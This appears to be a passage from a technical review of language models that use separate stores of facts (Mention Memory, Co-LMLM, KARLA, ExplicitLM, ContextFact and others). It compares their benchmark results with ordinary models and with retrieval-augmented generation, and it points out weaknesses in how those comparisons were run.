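de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Mention Memory*, stored a vector for each of about 150 million linked mentions in Wikipedia instead of one for each entity. A sentence usually reports one thing about an entity, so a mention's vector can represent that one thing, while an entity's vector has to blend everything. Each mention has a key, which the model searches, and a value, which it adds to the text's vectors. With two memory layers, the second lookup can build on the first. Asked for the nationality of the hero who killed Medusa, the model could first find Perseus and then look for a nationality.

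This design also has no fixed list of entities. To add a new one, a developer runs the mention encoder over some text about it and appends the resulting vectors to the memory. De Jong and colleagues report large improvements over Entities as Experts on checking claims and answering questions about entities. Part of the pretraining resembles coreference resolution, in that the model predicts whether two mentions, often with their names hidden, refer to the same entity. But the labels again come from linked Wikipedia mentions, so the task mostly involves names and descriptions in different passages, not pronouns.

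### Keeping facts out of the weights

If an edit fails because the weights still hold the old fact, one remedy is to stop the weights from learning it. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, using what they later called limited memory language models. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model trained on these examples marked the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. This produced 54.6 million triples. In the training text, a lookup precedes each fact. For example, a sentence about Napoleon's birth would contain a query for "Napoleon" and "birth date", then the date.

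The training loss excludes the tokens of the returned date, so the model learns to write the query and continue the sentence but is not trained to produce the date itself. When the trained model writes a query, a program finds the closest match among the stored triples and inserts its value into the text.

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models of 124 to 382 million parameters and compared each with an ordinary model of the same design trained on the same text. Their main measure was FActScore, the share of statements in a generated biography that a reference source supports. Their largest model scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model, and came close to the 34.0% of Llama 2 7B. On T-REx, the right answer appeared among the first five words 58.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model, but the share of answers with the right first token was almost the same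 (34.6% and 34.5%).

Many facts don't fit a triple, so *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) stores short pieces of text instead. It has 240 million of them from Wikipedia, each with a vector as its key. When the model produces a special token, its hidden state at that point serves as the query, so it doesn't have to write one, and the program inserts the piece of text with the most similar key. Training pairs each fact with a question it answers and makes their vectors similar, while making the vectors of mismatched facts and questions dissimilar.

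The table gives the results for 360 million parameters. All four rows use the same Wikipedia training text. PopQA has questions about obscure entities, and SimpleQA has short factual questions chosen to be difficult.

| Model | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA | T-REx | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| Lookup of triples | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
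| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM with lookups disabled | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

With lookups disabled, the model completes far fewer T-REx facts than the ordinary model, which is good evidence that training kept many facts out of its weights. It is less clear why its biographies are still more accurate than the ordinary model's.

A version trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7 on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. These scores are a poor basis for comparing the models' abilities, because SimpleQA is meant for models that answer from their weights, and this model could search a store of facts.

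*ExplicitLM* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the store inside the network, where every layer can use it. The store has a million entries of up to 16 tokens each, and people can read and change any entry. By default, a fifth of the entries are fixed facts, and the model can rewrite the rest during training. Each entry's key is split into two halves, and each half has a thousand possible values. The model can therefore find good candidates with 2,000 comparisons instead of a million, and it then picks the candidate most similar to the query.

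Yu and colleagues don't state the size of their model. After training on 50,000 examples, it chose the correct object of a fact 73.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for a transformer without the store. After 100,000 examples, the scores were 80.9% and 56.8%. On judging relations between entities, the store's advantage fell from 32 points with 10,000 examples to less than one point with 100,000. The comparison favours the store, because it contained all the test facts and the researchers had kept them out of the training data. The baseline's lowest score, 7.9% at choosing the object after 10,000 examples, is also hard to explain, because guessing among six candidates should give about 17%.

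### Giving an existing model a store

Two recent designs avoid the expense of pretraining a model from scratch. One of them, *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, June 2026), fine-tunes Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to query YAGO, a database with 109 million facts. The model has one special token for each of 99 relations. To give a city's population, it produces the token for population and then the city's name. A separate linking system finds the matching entry in YAGO, and the program inserts the number. GPT-5 mini wrote the training text, which consists of about 37,000 paragraphs based on facts from the database.

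On PopQA, the smallest model's score rose from 16.4% to 78.6% and the largest model's from 27.3% to 80.6%, so size made little difference once models could use the store. The baseline scores come from models with no fine-tuning. For the comparison with models fine-tuned on the same paragraphs without lookups, Crespin and colleagues report only perplexity, which fell on average from 7.03 to 5.89 with lookups, even when the calculation included the queries.

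KARLA was also tested on the kind of edit that Facts as Experts had failed on. The test replaced all the facts about each of 400 entities with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might get London's population and area. Without any retraining, the 4-billion-parameter KARLA model gave the new answer to 96.1% of the questions overall and 95.6% of those about the best-known quarter of the entities. A model with the same edited facts in its prompt scored 87.3% overall and 77.8% on that quarter, where it often gave the answer it had memorised. KARLA had been trained to take such values from the database, whereas Facts as Experts combines the stored facts with predictions from its weights.

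*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) leaves the weights of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B unchanged. It adds two trained networks that adjust the prediction of each word, and a store of questions with their answers. For each new question, the system finds the most similar stored question, and the model copies its answer if a small classifier accepts the match.

The average score on five sets of questions rose from 32.1 to 37.1 with Mistral and from 33.2 to 36.8 with Llama. The store held questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets, which may have helped with similar test questions. To test updates, the researchers stored the answers to 200 questions that each model had got wrong. Llama then answered all of them correctly and Mistral all but one, and only one of 400 other answers changed. But the test questions were worded exactly like the stored ones, so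 the test shows only that the system can retrieve an entry and leaves open whether it can use the fact in other ways.

### Stores without entities

A memory can improve a model even when its entries don't correspond to entities. *Mixture of Chapters* (Tibrewal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave a transformer up to 262,000 learned vectors, none of them assigned to a particular entity or fact. The model selects a few groups of these vectors for each text. Its validation loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.79, compared with 2.86 for an ordinary transformer that used as much computation. It also forgot less during later training, with accuracy on a set of science questions falling by 2.7 points instead of 6.7.

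The largest models with a lookup memory are from DeepSeek. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a table of learned vectors, in models trained on 262 billion tokens. The researchers derived one model with 27 billion parameters from an ordinary model of the same size, and built another with about 40 billion, of which 18.5 billion are in the table. Enlarging the table does not change the amount of computation. Feldman and colleagues point out that nobody can directly read or edit such a memory, so it adds capacity but lacks the main practical benefit of a store of facts.

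### Organising a conversation's records by entity

An assistant that talks to the same person for months needs facts that no encyclopedia contains. *ContextFact* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether organising such facts by entity helps. In its system, a language model extracts facts from each conversation, along with the people, projects and objects they concern. The system then decides which entries from different conversations refer to the same entity, checks these decisions against the original dialogue, and writes a record for each entity. Unlike the stores of world knowledge, this one therefore requires a form of coreference resolution, which an ordinary language model performs.

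A longer prompt could improve the answers regardless of its content. To control for this, Huang and colleagues gave each of three existing memory systems either more of its own records or about the same amount of text from the new entity records. The table shows accuracy on 1,540 questions about long conversations.

| Memory system | GPT-4.1 mini, more records | GPT-4.1 mini, entity records | Qwen3.5-27B, more records | Qwen3.5-27B, entity records |
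|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeCom | 80.6% | 84.7% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| SimpleMem | 83.4% | 84.8% | 77.0% | 78.4% |
| EMem | 83.1% | 84.2% | 80.3% | 82.3% |

The entity records helped in all six cases, by 1.1 to 8.1 points. However, the versions with entity records also used the new system's search method, while the versions without them kept their own search methods, so some of the gain may come from better search.

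A test within the new system avoids this problem. On questions that combine several pieces of evidence, replacing ten entity records with twenty more facts lowered accuracy from 84.0% to 81.2%, although the prompt became longer and covered more of the relevant dialogue. The difference is eight questions out of 282, so it is only modest support for organising by entity. On the 96 questions that also needed general knowledge, adding entity records to the fact-only version lowered accuracy by three to five points.

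### Weighing the case for a store

A store is most useful for rare entities if it holds facts in readable form, because a written fact needs to occur only once. Entities as Experts, which stores entities as learned vectors, did much worse on answers that had occurred fewer than a hundred times in its training text, since learned vectors need examples just as ordinary weights do.

Scaling up an ordinary model doesn't easily make up for the lack of a separate store of facts. SmolLM2 is a family of ordinary models trained on trillions of tokens. Its TriviaQA score rises from 25.4 at 360 million parameters to 45.1 at 1.7 billion, which is higher than the 36.9 of the web-trained Co-LMLM with 360 million. On PopQA, which covers obscure entities, the same increase in size raises SmolLM2's score only from 22.7 to 24.0, while Co-LMLM scores 50.6. Much larger models store many more rare facts, but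 those facts are no easier to correct.

The main technical difficulty is finding the right entry. When asked which early aviator flew a plane called Jason, Entities as Experts linked "Jason" to the figure from Greek mythology and answered "Icarus". In a sample of 100 questions, the model linked at least one name wrongly in 13, and it did worse on these than on questions with no names. KARLA's PopQA scores don't reflect this difficulty, because the researchers replaced ambiguous names with Wikipedia article titles. Co-LMLM has no separate linking step, but most of its errors on PopQA still come from retrieving the wrong text.

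A store of facts is queried using vectors from an ordinary language model, so it relies on the information about identity that those vectors carry from pretraining. Recent systems also rely on ordinary models for their labels. Entities as Experts used links that Wikipedia's editors had made by hand, whereas the recent systems get their annotations from general-purpose language models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This removes much of the annotation cost that made EntityNLM's approach hard to scale, but it also means that the systems depend on ordinary models to recognise entities and facts.

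Separate stores of facts also have limited coverage. The facts stored by Verga and colleagues were enough to answer only 51.3% of the questions in one of their two test sets. Entities as Experts has no vectors for dates, and KARLA needs more training before it can use a new relation. When KARLA finds no matching fact, it relies on its weights, which are prone to their usual errors. Co-LMLM's pieces of text cover more, but the web-trained version needs an index with 2.2 billion entries.

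The most serious competitor to these stores is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and puts them into the prompt. It works with almost any model and needs no special pretraining. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, retrieval did better than their own model at completing T-REx facts (75.8% vs. 58.7%) and worse on biographies (20.1% vs. 23.9%). Neither difference is reliable, because they seem to have added retrieval to OpenAI's original GPT-2 and not to their own equally trained baseline. The scores without retrieval match those of OpenAI's model.

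The KARLA paper uses the same models and database to compare KARLA with retrieval, which puts an entity's facts into the prompt. Retrieval gave slightly more accurate biographies at three of the four model sizes, although the paper says that KARLA was better. On PopQA, KARLA led by 22 to 25 points, but by only 2 to 11 without the short entity descriptions it also receives. Its clearest advantage over retrieval was on facts that contradict what the model had learned.

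Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. The two studies that kept facts out of the weights during pretraining used models with at most 382 million parameters, and Feldman and colleagues leave larger models to future work. They also identify a problem with building a full assistant this way. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states that serve as queries, so the keys in the store may no longer match them.
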